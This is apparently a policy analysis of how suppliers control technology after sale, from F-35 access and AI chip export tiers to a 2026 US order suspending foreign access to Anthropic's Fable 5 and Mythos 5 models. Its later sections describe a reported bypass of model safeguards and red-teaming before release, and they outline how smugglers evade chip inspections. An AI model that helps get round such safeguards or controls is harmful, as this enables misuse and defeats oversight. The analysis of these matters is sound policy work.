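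The first S-400 parts arrived in Turkey on 12 July 2019, and the United States announced the country's removal from the F-35 programme five days later. It argued that the radar of an S-400 operating near F-35s could help Russia learn to detect them. AIN (2019) reported that Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of procurement, also stressed the risk to the places where the programme builds, repairs and houses the aircraft. In its *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019), the Turkish foreign ministry called the claim baseless and complained that Washington had not answered its proposal for a joint working group.

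Enforcement was easy in one respect, because the aircraft had not left the United States. Lockheed Martin formally handed over the first one in Texas in 2018, but it stayed in the country for pilot training. Six jets built for Turkey remain in storage in the United States, according to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*. The Pentagon estimated that Turkish companies would lose more than $9 billion in contracts over the life of the programme. Congress banned F-35 transfers to Turkey in December 2019, and a year later the United States sanctioned Turkey's arms procurement agency.

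Turkey nevertheless kept the missiles for seven years. On 1 December 2026, President Trump said that it had agreed to "get rid of" them and would get F-35s (Cyprus Mail, *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*, 2026). Two American cabinet secretaries must certify that Turkey no longer possesses the S-400s or any related equipment or personnel, so moving them to another site will not be enough. Turkey must also give credible assurances that it will not buy them again. The restrictions can be waived 90 days after the certification. Russia also claims control over re-export, and its foreign minister says that Turkey needs Moscow's approval to give the missiles to a third country.

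The threat of removal from the F-35 programme did not stop Turkey from buying the S-400s. Removing Turkey protected the F-35, but for years it did not persuade Turkey to give up the missiles. If Turkey does give them up, part of the reason will be that it wants at least 40 F-35s. Other reasons will be the improved relationship between the US and Turkish presidents and the Turkish defence minister's wish for a settlement before the Democratic Party takes control of Congress in early 2027.

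### Intelligence and software supplied as a service

A supplier can stop a service such as intelligence sharing far more quickly than it can ground a fleet it has already delivered. The United States stopped military aid to Ukraine on 3 March 2025, and two days later the CIA director confirmed that Washington had also paused intelligence sharing. The United States agreed to resume both on 11 March, after talks with Ukrainian officials in Saudi Arabia, so the intelligence pause lasted about a week.

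Ukraine immediately lost access to commercial satellite images that it received through a US government service, and Maxar, the company that supplied them, confirmed the suspension. The effect on the fighting is harder to measure. Ukrainian troops were retreating from Russia's Kursk region that week, but Russian forces had been pressing them there before the pause. France said it would keep supplying its own intelligence, although it has far fewer satellites than the United States.

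The pause shows why a service appeals to a supplier that wants leverage. It took effect at once, required no inspections and was easy to reverse. For the same reasons, other customers could easily imagine it happening to them. Trevithick and Rogoway link the return of the kill-switch stories directly to the cut-off of Ukraine.

On 25 March 2025, two weeks after the United States agreed to resume sharing, NATO's communications agency completed a contract to buy the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The software uses AI to combine battlefield data and help commanders find targets and plan operations. The American armed forces use a system of the same name. NATO assigned its own edition, MSS NATO, to Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. In its announcement, NATO stressed that the purchase had taken only six months, but it gave no price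 and did not explain how its edition differed from the American one.

It is therefore unclear whether NATO bought a lower tier or nearly the same product with different data. It is also unclear who can change the software and how long it would work without Palantir's support, which would help show how dependent the alliance has become. An American officer has always headed Allied Command Operations, so if Washington cut off the system, it would damage a command led by one of its own. An ally that bought the same software for its national forces would not have that protection.

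### Dependence as a reason to leave

European buyers reacted to the events of March 2025 within days. Fortune (2025) reported that Canada and several European countries were reconsidering the F-35, partly because it needs constant upgrades that the United States controls. In August, Spain ruled out buying it and said it would choose between two European alternatives. In September, Denmark picked a French-Italian air defence system over the American Patriot, though it cited price and delivery time.

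The European Union went further and put this concern into its rules. In May 2025 it created SAFE, a fund that lends member states up to €150 billion to buy arms. Components from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few associated countries generally may not exceed 35% of a product's cost. For complex equipment such as air and missile defences, the contractor must also be able to change the design without restrictions from other countries. A contractor would struggle to meet that condition if an American company withheld the product's source code.

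Yet many of the same governments kept buying. Britain announced in June 2025 that it would order twelve F-35s able to carry American nuclear bombs. Denmark ordered 16 more F-35s in October, a month after rejecting the Patriot and during a dispute with Washington over Greenland. Lockheed Martin expects about 600 F-35s to be based in Europe by 2035. Turkey, which has been developing its own stealth fighter, still wants the F-35.

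The Danish decisions probably differed because of what else was on sale. Europe makes long-range air defences, but it has no stealth fighter and will not have one for years. Justin Bronk, an air-power analyst at the British think tank RUSI, estimated in 2025 that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35. He also argued that a country relying on American satellites, communications and munitions has bigger worries than the F-35's mission data, since replacing the aircraft alone would leave it nearly as dependent as before.

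However, continued orders are weak evidence that partners accept the arrangement. Air forces keep fighters for decades, and a country with 27 F-35s has good training and maintenance reasons to buy 16 more. Partners that wanted to leave would first change their research budgets and their purchases of things that are easier to replace, which is where SAFE directs its money. If so, the supplier's control may look secure from orders for ten or fifteen years and then weaken quickly once a substitute enters service.

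The United States could reassure its partners by offering them terms closer to Israel's, which would let them maintain the aircraft at home and operate it outside the shared network. It would then rely mainly on its control of spare parts for leverage, and would find it harder to stop a partner from modifying the aircraft or using it in a war that Washington opposed.

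## Sorting countries into tiers for AI chips and data centres

A supplier has much less control over an AI chip after delivery than over a fighter aircraft. The chip can run for years without spare parts or approved updates, and a smuggler can carry several in a suitcase. The owner can also rent it out over the internet to a customer in another country. American officials have therefore concentrated on deciding in advance which countries and companies may have advanced chips, and how many.

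### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), the rule started with a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. Exceptions to that requirement sorted countries into three groups. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts 18 exempt allies and about 120 countries with capped imports.

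| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt allies | Britain, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea | No cap for companies based there |
| Middle group | Poland, Switzerland, Israel, Singapore, the UAE | A quota for each country |
| Adversaries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Barred |

The standard quota for each country was 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s (at 15,800 TPP each) or 14,600 of the newer B300s. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its quota. A single buyer could also order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the quota, so the rule would have had little effect on most universities and hospitals.

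Companies could avoid the quota by earning trusted status for their data centres, which required strict physical security, cybersecurity and checks on staff and suppliers. A company headquartered in a middle-group country could apply to build in one country at a time, with a limit of about 320,000 H100s in each by the end of 2027. A company from the United States or one of the 18 exempt allies could get a single approval for the whole middle group, but it had to keep at least 75% of its advanced computing in the United States and those allies, and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

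An American cloud company with a million H100s could have put at most 250,000 in the middle group and at most 70,000 in any one country there, so it would have needed at least four countries to use its full allowance. But 70,000 was more than a country's entire quota, so a middle country that wanted a lot of computing would have found it easiest to host an American company's data centre. Washington would then have had legal authority over the operator as well as the chips.

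Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle group, including Poland and Portugal, both NATO members. On the day the rule was announced, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The division was also awkward in practice because goods move between EU countries without customs checks. Nvidia called the rule "misguided", and Microsoft warned that countries subject to caps would turn to China.

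Biden's officials answered that controls aimed only at China could not stop chips from reaching it through other countries. They also wanted the most powerful AI systems to be trained in the United States or allied countries, and argued that few countries would come near their quotas. Microsoft's warning depended on how soon a capped country could buy chips elsewhere, and the officials had the better case on this point in the short run. In June 2025 a Commerce Department official estimated that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. The damage to relations was a stronger objection, because a friendly government could resent its ranking even if it never reached its quota.

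The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, complaining that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the requirements due to take effect on 15 May, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, which left companies unsure for eighteen months which parts still applied.

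### Deals with the Gulf states

President Trump announced large chip deals on a visit to the Gulf in the week of the withdrawal. According to press reports, a preliminary agreement allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. A fifth would go to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. If all 500,000 were B200s, one year's supply would come to 18 billion TPP, about 23 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year quota.

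In return, the UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, prevent diversion, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, announced plans to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000.

The licences came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. That is about 1.9 billion TPP for each company, more than twice the old quota for a whole country but far below the numbers announced in May.

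BIS gave the UAE a more permanent arrangement in July 2026. It moved the country into a group that qualifies for more licence exceptions. There is also a separate system for approving companies to receive AI chips (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026), under which certain named parties don't need a licence (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility*, 2026). Every end user in a transaction must be on the approved list, and Conventus Law (2026) notes that even an American company's UAE subsidiary has to apply.

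BIS must approve each recipient by name, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026), which corrects some press reports that the change made advanced computing hardware licence-free for the UAE. The arrangement resembles the Authorised User system under AUKUS, but it has no list excluding the most advanced chips. An approved company can receive the same chips as an American one. The United States restricts who can have them and, in individual licences, how many they can have.

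### The AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025 under Executive Order 14320, mainly promotes sales. It invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, servers, data systems, AI models, security and applications. The Commerce Department selects packages for government support, which can include loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. A complete package may appeal to a country that lacks the engineers to assemble a system from parts and might otherwise buy a Chinese one. The companies must still comply with export controls, so the program doesn't entitle buyers to any chips they couldn't already get.

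Pax Silica is a group of countries that the State Department formed in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other inputs to AI. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration, and the UAE joined a month later. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the EU and several European governments signed up in 2026 while Washington was restricting their access to the most advanced AI models. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments had decided to join, use American technology where they could and "build around" what they couldn't.

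Of these arrangements, only the UAE's gives a partner something close to a lower tier, because BIS has written down who may receive chips without a licence. The Exports Program offers money and convenience, and Pax Silica offers a place in discussions about supply chains. Pax Silica membership gave Singapore little protection in November 2026.

### Five countries that now need licences

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable and can add others. The rule also dropped the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which leaves most of Europe free to buy advanced chips for ordinary civil use.

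| Destination | When a licence is required | How BIS treats applications |
|---|---|---|
| Most of Europe, Japan, South Korea | Only for restricted users or uses | Depends on the restriction |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Unless the user or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States | Case by case |
| UAE | Unless every party is on the approved list | Presumes approval |
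| Saudi Arabia and others in the same control groups | Generally | Presumes approval |
| China and Macau | Always | Case by case for certain weaker chips, otherwise presumes refusal |

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out the presumptions for the Gulf states and China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that, for the five countries, BIS will consider the effect on American security, the strength of the country's export controls and how well it cooperates on enforcement. A Saudi application therefore starts from a better position than one from Singapore, even though Singapore is a founding signatory of Pax Silica. The difference probably reflects the routes chips have taken in the past more than how friendly the governments are.

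American companies in the five countries can receive chips without a licence if the supplier reports to BIS every month. The reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* predicts that the exclusion will let Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep expanding in Singapore while local competitors have to wait for licences. The Diffusion Rule would have favoured American cloud companies too, but it also offered foreign companies a trusted status, which BIS has now abolished.

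The exclusion may change. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the president has talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

The affected governments responded cautiously. Singapore said it was studying the rule and asked how its companies could obtain "trusted access", according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Malaysia has more data centres at stake. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reported that its second finance minister promised in an interview on 25 November to comply. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the country's economic growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower if data centres were disrupted for six months and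 a quarter of construction was postponed.

Within a week the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, qualified that promise. He accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Although Malaysia cannot make Nvidia sell to a Chinese-owned data centre, it can decline to help investigate one. BIS has said it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status under American export rules.

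The rule also makes it harder for designers of advanced chips to use contract manufacturers, which need a licence unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". Holland & Knight notes that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify, so those without BIS approval face immediate disruption.

### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

Since November 2023, American law has required a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS restated this on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The guidance came amid questions, reported by Quartz (2026), about Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia. But a Chinese company could instead rent time on chips in someone else's data centre, and BIS had previously advised that providing computing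 power was a service outside its rules.

The November rule addresses this with a control that applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing to restricted companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 220 B300s, and Nvidia sells that many B300s in about three 72-chip cabinets.

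That is a small amount of computing power for training a leading model, but it is still useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, for the main training of its V3 model in 2024. The same training would take about five months on 760 chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and notes that the Diffusion Rule had allowed low-volume orders of more than twice that amount without a licence.

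BIS adds up the capacity of connected sites that share work as a single system, so a data centre cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among them. A Chinese company could apparently still rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators. Like the computer clusters of the 1990s, these separate sites would be poor at some work, such as training one large model, but they could run copies of a finished model for different users.

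BIS also claims that an older rule already required a licence where a restricted company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of a data centre's computing. The two tests catch different arrangements:

| Data centre | Rented to a Chinese company | TPP rented | Share | Test that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 | 9.5 million | 60% | Older rule, as BIS reads it |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | 15.8 million | 10% | New rule |
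| 10,000 H100s | 500 | 7.9 million | 5% | Neither |

Companies that relied on a narrower reading of the older rule may now be liable for past contracts, and BIS has advised violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's claims about earlier arrangements contestable.

The new control also applies after delivery. If a Thai data centre buys chips to serve local banks and two years later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Operators that already provide significant computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. American-run data centres abroad are not exempt from this control, although they are exempt from the licence requirement in the five countries.

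BIS made an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. A Chinese video service can therefore rent thousands of chips to choose what its users see next, but not to generate videos. The same chips can do both, so BIS depends on the data centre's operator to notice if the customer changes what it runs.

Suppliers must find out whether the data centre's customers have Chinese owners, and must treat missing information as a warning sign. The control also covers a non-Chinese customer that is training a model for a Chinese company. So a data centre may need to know who its customers' customers are, and it may not have the right to ask under its existing contracts.

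The legal basis for the new control is uncertain. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of it, because Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill BIS had supported that would have given it authority over remote computing. BIS has tried to regulate a service under a law about goods by treating a change of customer as a transfer of the chips. A court could accept that reasoning for a data centre that buys chips specifically for a Chinese customer but reject it for one that changes customers years later.

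### How chips reach China through other countries

Singapore's trade figures show why diversion is hard to measure. The country accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1% of the chips, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, because companies pay for them there and have them delivered elsewhere. This is normal business practice, so a dishonest buyer does not look unusual when the company paying for a server and the company receiving it are in different countries.

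In a typical smuggling case, a company in a country with few restrictions orders servers and names itself as the user. It then ships them on with false paperwork, sometimes through another country. Prosecutors have brought several cases:

| Case | Route or method | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025: three men charged with fraud | Allegedly false statements about who would use servers, which went on to Malaysia | About $390 million of servers |
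| Florida, November 2025: four people charged | Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100 chips exported, plus attempts to send newer ones |
| Texas, December 2025: a company and its owner had pleaded guilty | False labels and shipping papers | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s exported or nearly exported |
| New York, March 2026: three people linked to the server maker Super Micro charged | A company in South-East Asia | $2.5 billion of servers sold to it, many allegedly sent on to China |

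The total number of smuggled chips is much harder to estimate. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate of 140,000 would be nearly three times the Diffusion Rule's three-year quota for a middle country. Criminal cases cannot narrow this wide range much because they include only people who were caught.

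The largest known dispute concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years and denies diverting any to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Singapore began investigating it in February 2025 over possible false declarations, and an on-site check followed that June. Such a check can show whether the chips are in the building, but it reveals much less about who is renting them. Renting them to Chinese companies was widely considered legal until the November rule, and Chinese AI companies reportedly hurried to reserve capacity abroad before it appeared.

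Even counting chips can fail. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the group put serial-number labels from real servers on thousands of non-working replicas and set them out for inspectors to find. An inspector who only compared the labels with a list would have found nothing wrong.

Electricity use is harder to fake. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them running at full power need about 7 megawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment. If a data centre that bought 10,000 draws only 2 megawatts, most of them are either idle or somewhere else. Malaysia seems to have this kind of comparison in mind. Its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required a permit to export or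 transship American AI chips. American officials have reportedly hidden tracking devices in some shipments, which can expose a smuggling route but can't show where shipments without trackers go.

### Checking a chip's location remotely

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed that exported AI chips should be able to verify their own location. One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the computer measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than:

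Maximum distance in km = 300 × reply time in milliseconds / 2

If a computer in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km. It cannot be in China, because a reply from Hainan, the nearest large Chinese territory, would travel about 2,000 km and take at least 13 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. But a 30-millisecond reply proves little, because the chip could be in China or on a slow network in Malaysia. The method therefore works best with trusted computers near every large data centre. It also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, since a machine in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in China.

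Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed optional software that could help data-centre operators see where their chips were. Compulsory checks would be more useful for enforcement, because smugglers have no reason to install optional software. But they could put off buyers who already worry about hidden controls. Chinese regulators raised that worry about the H20, and European newspapers raised it about the F-35. Buyers would probably accept a check that reports only a maximum distance more readily than one that can also disable the chip.

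Neither version shows who is using the chip. If a data centre kept every chip in Malaysia and rented them to a company in Shenzhen, it would pass every location check, and officials would need the customer records to find out who was using them.

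## Controlling foreign access to AI models offered as a service

In June 2026, the United States ordered one company to keep two AI models from foreigners, and Americans lost access to them the same evening. In principle, a company should be able to give different customers different levels of access more easily with a model it offers over the internet than with any chip or aircraft. It already holds the kind of customer records that chip inspectors struggle to get. It also keeps the model's parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, on computers it owns or rents, and sends out only answers.

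### Dividing customers, requests and versions

The simplest method is for the company to let only approved organisations use its most capable model, checking each account before it accepts a request. The check identifies the account, but not the person using it or where the answer goes afterwards.

A company can also give every customer the same model but use safeguards to block some of what the model can do. The company can train it to refuse certain requests, and can run separate programs, called classifiers, that read requests and answers and stop those on forbidden subjects.

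Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic, combine these methods. They are one underlying model with different safeguards, as TechSpot explains. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strict safeguards against its use for cyberattacks and other misuse. It reserved Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, for approved organisations that look for weaknesses in software.

Stricter safeguards also block more harmless requests. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are serious attempts at misuse, and that the safeguards stop 95 of them along with 1% of harmless requests, or about 10,000. If tightening the safeguards lets them catch 99 harmful requests but raises the share of harmless requests stopped to 3%, the company interrupts about 20,000 more harmless requests to catch four more harmful ones. These numbers are illustrative, but Anthropic has acknowledged that many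 users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad. A company can reduce the annoyance by passing doubtful requests to an older, weaker model instead of refusing them.

A third method is to give some customers the newest model and others an older one, as the United States has done with chips. But AI companies release new versions every few months, so the supplier has to decide repeatedly who may have the latest.

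### Mythos Preview and Mythos 5

Press accounts often call two different models "Mythos". Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 to a small group of partners through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Anthropic chose the partners itself, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an evaluation of Mythos Preview the same month. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Approved organisations thus had a tool that could sometimes carry out a long attack by itself, and they were supposed to use it to find their own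 weaknesses before an attacker did.

Mythos 5, the later model, was released in June alongside Fable 5. The government's order of 12 June named only these two, and Anthropic said customers would keep access to all its other models. Mythos 5 had been available for only about three days when the order arrived, so reports that allies were "already relying on Mythos" by then must refer mainly to Mythos Preview.

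### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed letter" signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter lets BIS require one company to get a licence for particular exports without first publishing a rule. The order covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

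Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone late that evening.

The government said little in public about its reasons. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal grounds in the letter. These are the power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

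The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

The case for acting on that report was serious. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model, only the safeguards kept ordinary customers from using it to find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. If the safeguards failed broadly, anyone with an account would have access to the frontier tier. A foreign intelligence service could quietly collect flaws for days and would still have them after the model was withdrawn. A mistaken suspension, by contrast, is easy to reverse. Mayer Brown doubts the order's legal basis but accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities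 gave BIS factual grounds for seeing a risk.

Anthropic disputed how serious the failure was in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. It distinguished a narrow bypass, which unlocks some information in specific circumstances, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of abilities. The American government, the British institute and private testers had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before release, and nobody had found a universal bypass.

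The company also objected to the standard the government seemed to apply. When it released Fable 5, it had said it suspected that no developer could make safeguards perfect. It aimed to make bypasses narrow or expensive and to watch for the ones that succeeded, which is why it kept customers' data for 30 days. It argued that if one narrow failure justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new model.

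Finally, Anthropic objected to the procedure. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute, with clear rules and technical evidence. It had received only verbal evidence, and the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic's strongest point is its comparison with other models. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deny foreign spies any capability shown in the demonstration. This is a new form of the foreign availability problem, in which the substitute is sold by another American company. But the demonstration showed only what one team had done, and officials had to consider what a hostile government might do with the same technique and more time. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial interest in having the demonstration seen as minor, and the government released no evidence that outsiders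 could use to check the company's interpretation.

Nationality was a poor test under either view of the risk. A bypass works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and a foreign intelligence officer can use an account in an American's name. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the government had been loosening chip controls for China while cutting off close allies.

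### What an enforceable tier would have needed

Anthropic needed to know each user's nationality to carry out the order as written. An online service normally has a user's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which shows citizenship. Judging by location, for example, would misclassify both an American on holiday in Spain and a Spanish student in Boston.

Anthropic first had to define who counted as foreign. Its statement used the term "any foreign national", while Mayer Brown describes the order as covering any "foreign person", a term that normally excludes permanent residents of the United States. This difference affects millions of people. Someone also had to decide how to treat dual nationals, whom the State and Commerce departments classify differently.

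Anthropic then needed proof of each user's nationality or residence status. It could have asked for a passport or residence card and had a specialist firm check it, but arranging this for a large service would take weeks. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic, and a check that was 99.9% accurate would misjudge 100,000 people in every 100 million. American export law can penalise a company for an unintentional violation, so Anthropic had reason to shut the service down rather than accept a small error rate.

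Business customers were a harder problem, because many people and programs can share one company account. Legion, a Californian legal software company, used Fable 5 to build its product, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. Even if Anthropic had verified that Legion was American, foreigners could still have used the model through its account. To prevent that, Legion would have had to check its own staff, give the eligible ones separate credentials and keep records for an audit. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such internal controls.

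Customers that build the model into their own products would have had to apply the same test to their users. Anthropic also had to deny its own foreign staff access to the model, which some of them presumably maintained.

A workable order would have defined who was eligible and what proof was enough, made business customers responsible for their own users, and allowed time for the change. Anthropic had an evening, whereas the November 2026 rule on renting chips gave data centres 90 days to get a licence.

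Approving organisations instead of individuals, as AUKUS does with its Authorised Users, would have been much easier. Each approved organisation would answer for its staff, whatever their nationality, and the supplier would need to vet hundreds of parties instead of millions. Mythos 5 already worked roughly this way, but Fable 5 could not, because a product for the general public has no list of approved customers. Safeguards are the only practical way to create a tier for such a product, and the dispute was about whether Fable 5's safeguards had failed.

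### How the restrictions ended

The G7 leaders met in France the following week and discussed, among other subjects, access for "trusted partners". Allies had new reason to ask for it. In a memorandum on 5 June, a week before the order, the president had told American security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary could disable an AI system their personnel depended on. Just Security pointed out that Washington had now made Anthropic disable such systems for allied governments. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

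In a second letter, dated 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The letter did not release Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

Commerce exempted organisations together with all their staff, which removed the test that Anthropic had been unable to apply. Oddly, a Canadian engineer employed by an approved American power company could presumably use Mythos 5, but the Canadian government could not. The more dangerous version of the model became available again before the safer one because its users were few and known.

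On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added more safeguards. Fable 5 started to return on 1 July, for foreigners as well as Americans. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, it would now pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic had therefore kept a single worldwide product and made it somewhat less useful to everyone.

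Mythos 5 was treated differently. In a statement published by MLex (2026), Anthropic said the model was cleared for American organisations and that the company would "coordinate with the government" to expand access to other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. The licence requirement no longer applied, but foreign partners were still waiting for access, which from then on seems to have depended on an understanding between the company and the White House.

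### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Commerce's order depended on three legal claims: that export law covers AI models, that a foreigner who uses one remotely receives an export, and that the stated grounds justified a worldwide licence requirement. Mayer Brown found difficulties with all three.

Export law covers goods, software and technology. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce's letter did not identify that item. The regulations mention "models" in their definition, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and has nothing to do with AI. The Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, had covered a model's weights, or parameters, which a person can copy and carry away. The chip rule of November 2026 removed the entry on weights, as Holland & Knight noted. That entry was the published control that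 came closest to covering the two models the government had treated as too dangerous for any foreigner five months earlier.

BIS had previously told companies the opposite about remote use. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it held that running software on someone else's computer is not an export if the user receives no controlled technology or source code. Companies relied on this advice when building their cloud businesses, and all three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

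The best reply is that a model's answer can be an export. If a model on an American server writes attack software for a user in another country, that software leaves the United States, and ordinary export rules may cover it. Mayer Brown says the letter could be read more narrowly in this way, with BIS worried about the models' offensive output and not claiming authority over AI models in general. That could justify controlling certain answers, but it is a weak basis for stopping a Canadian programmer from using Fable 5 to build software for lawyers.

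The legal basis for a worldwide order is also doubtful. The rule on military-intelligence users names particular countries. Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case in which BIS had used it to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

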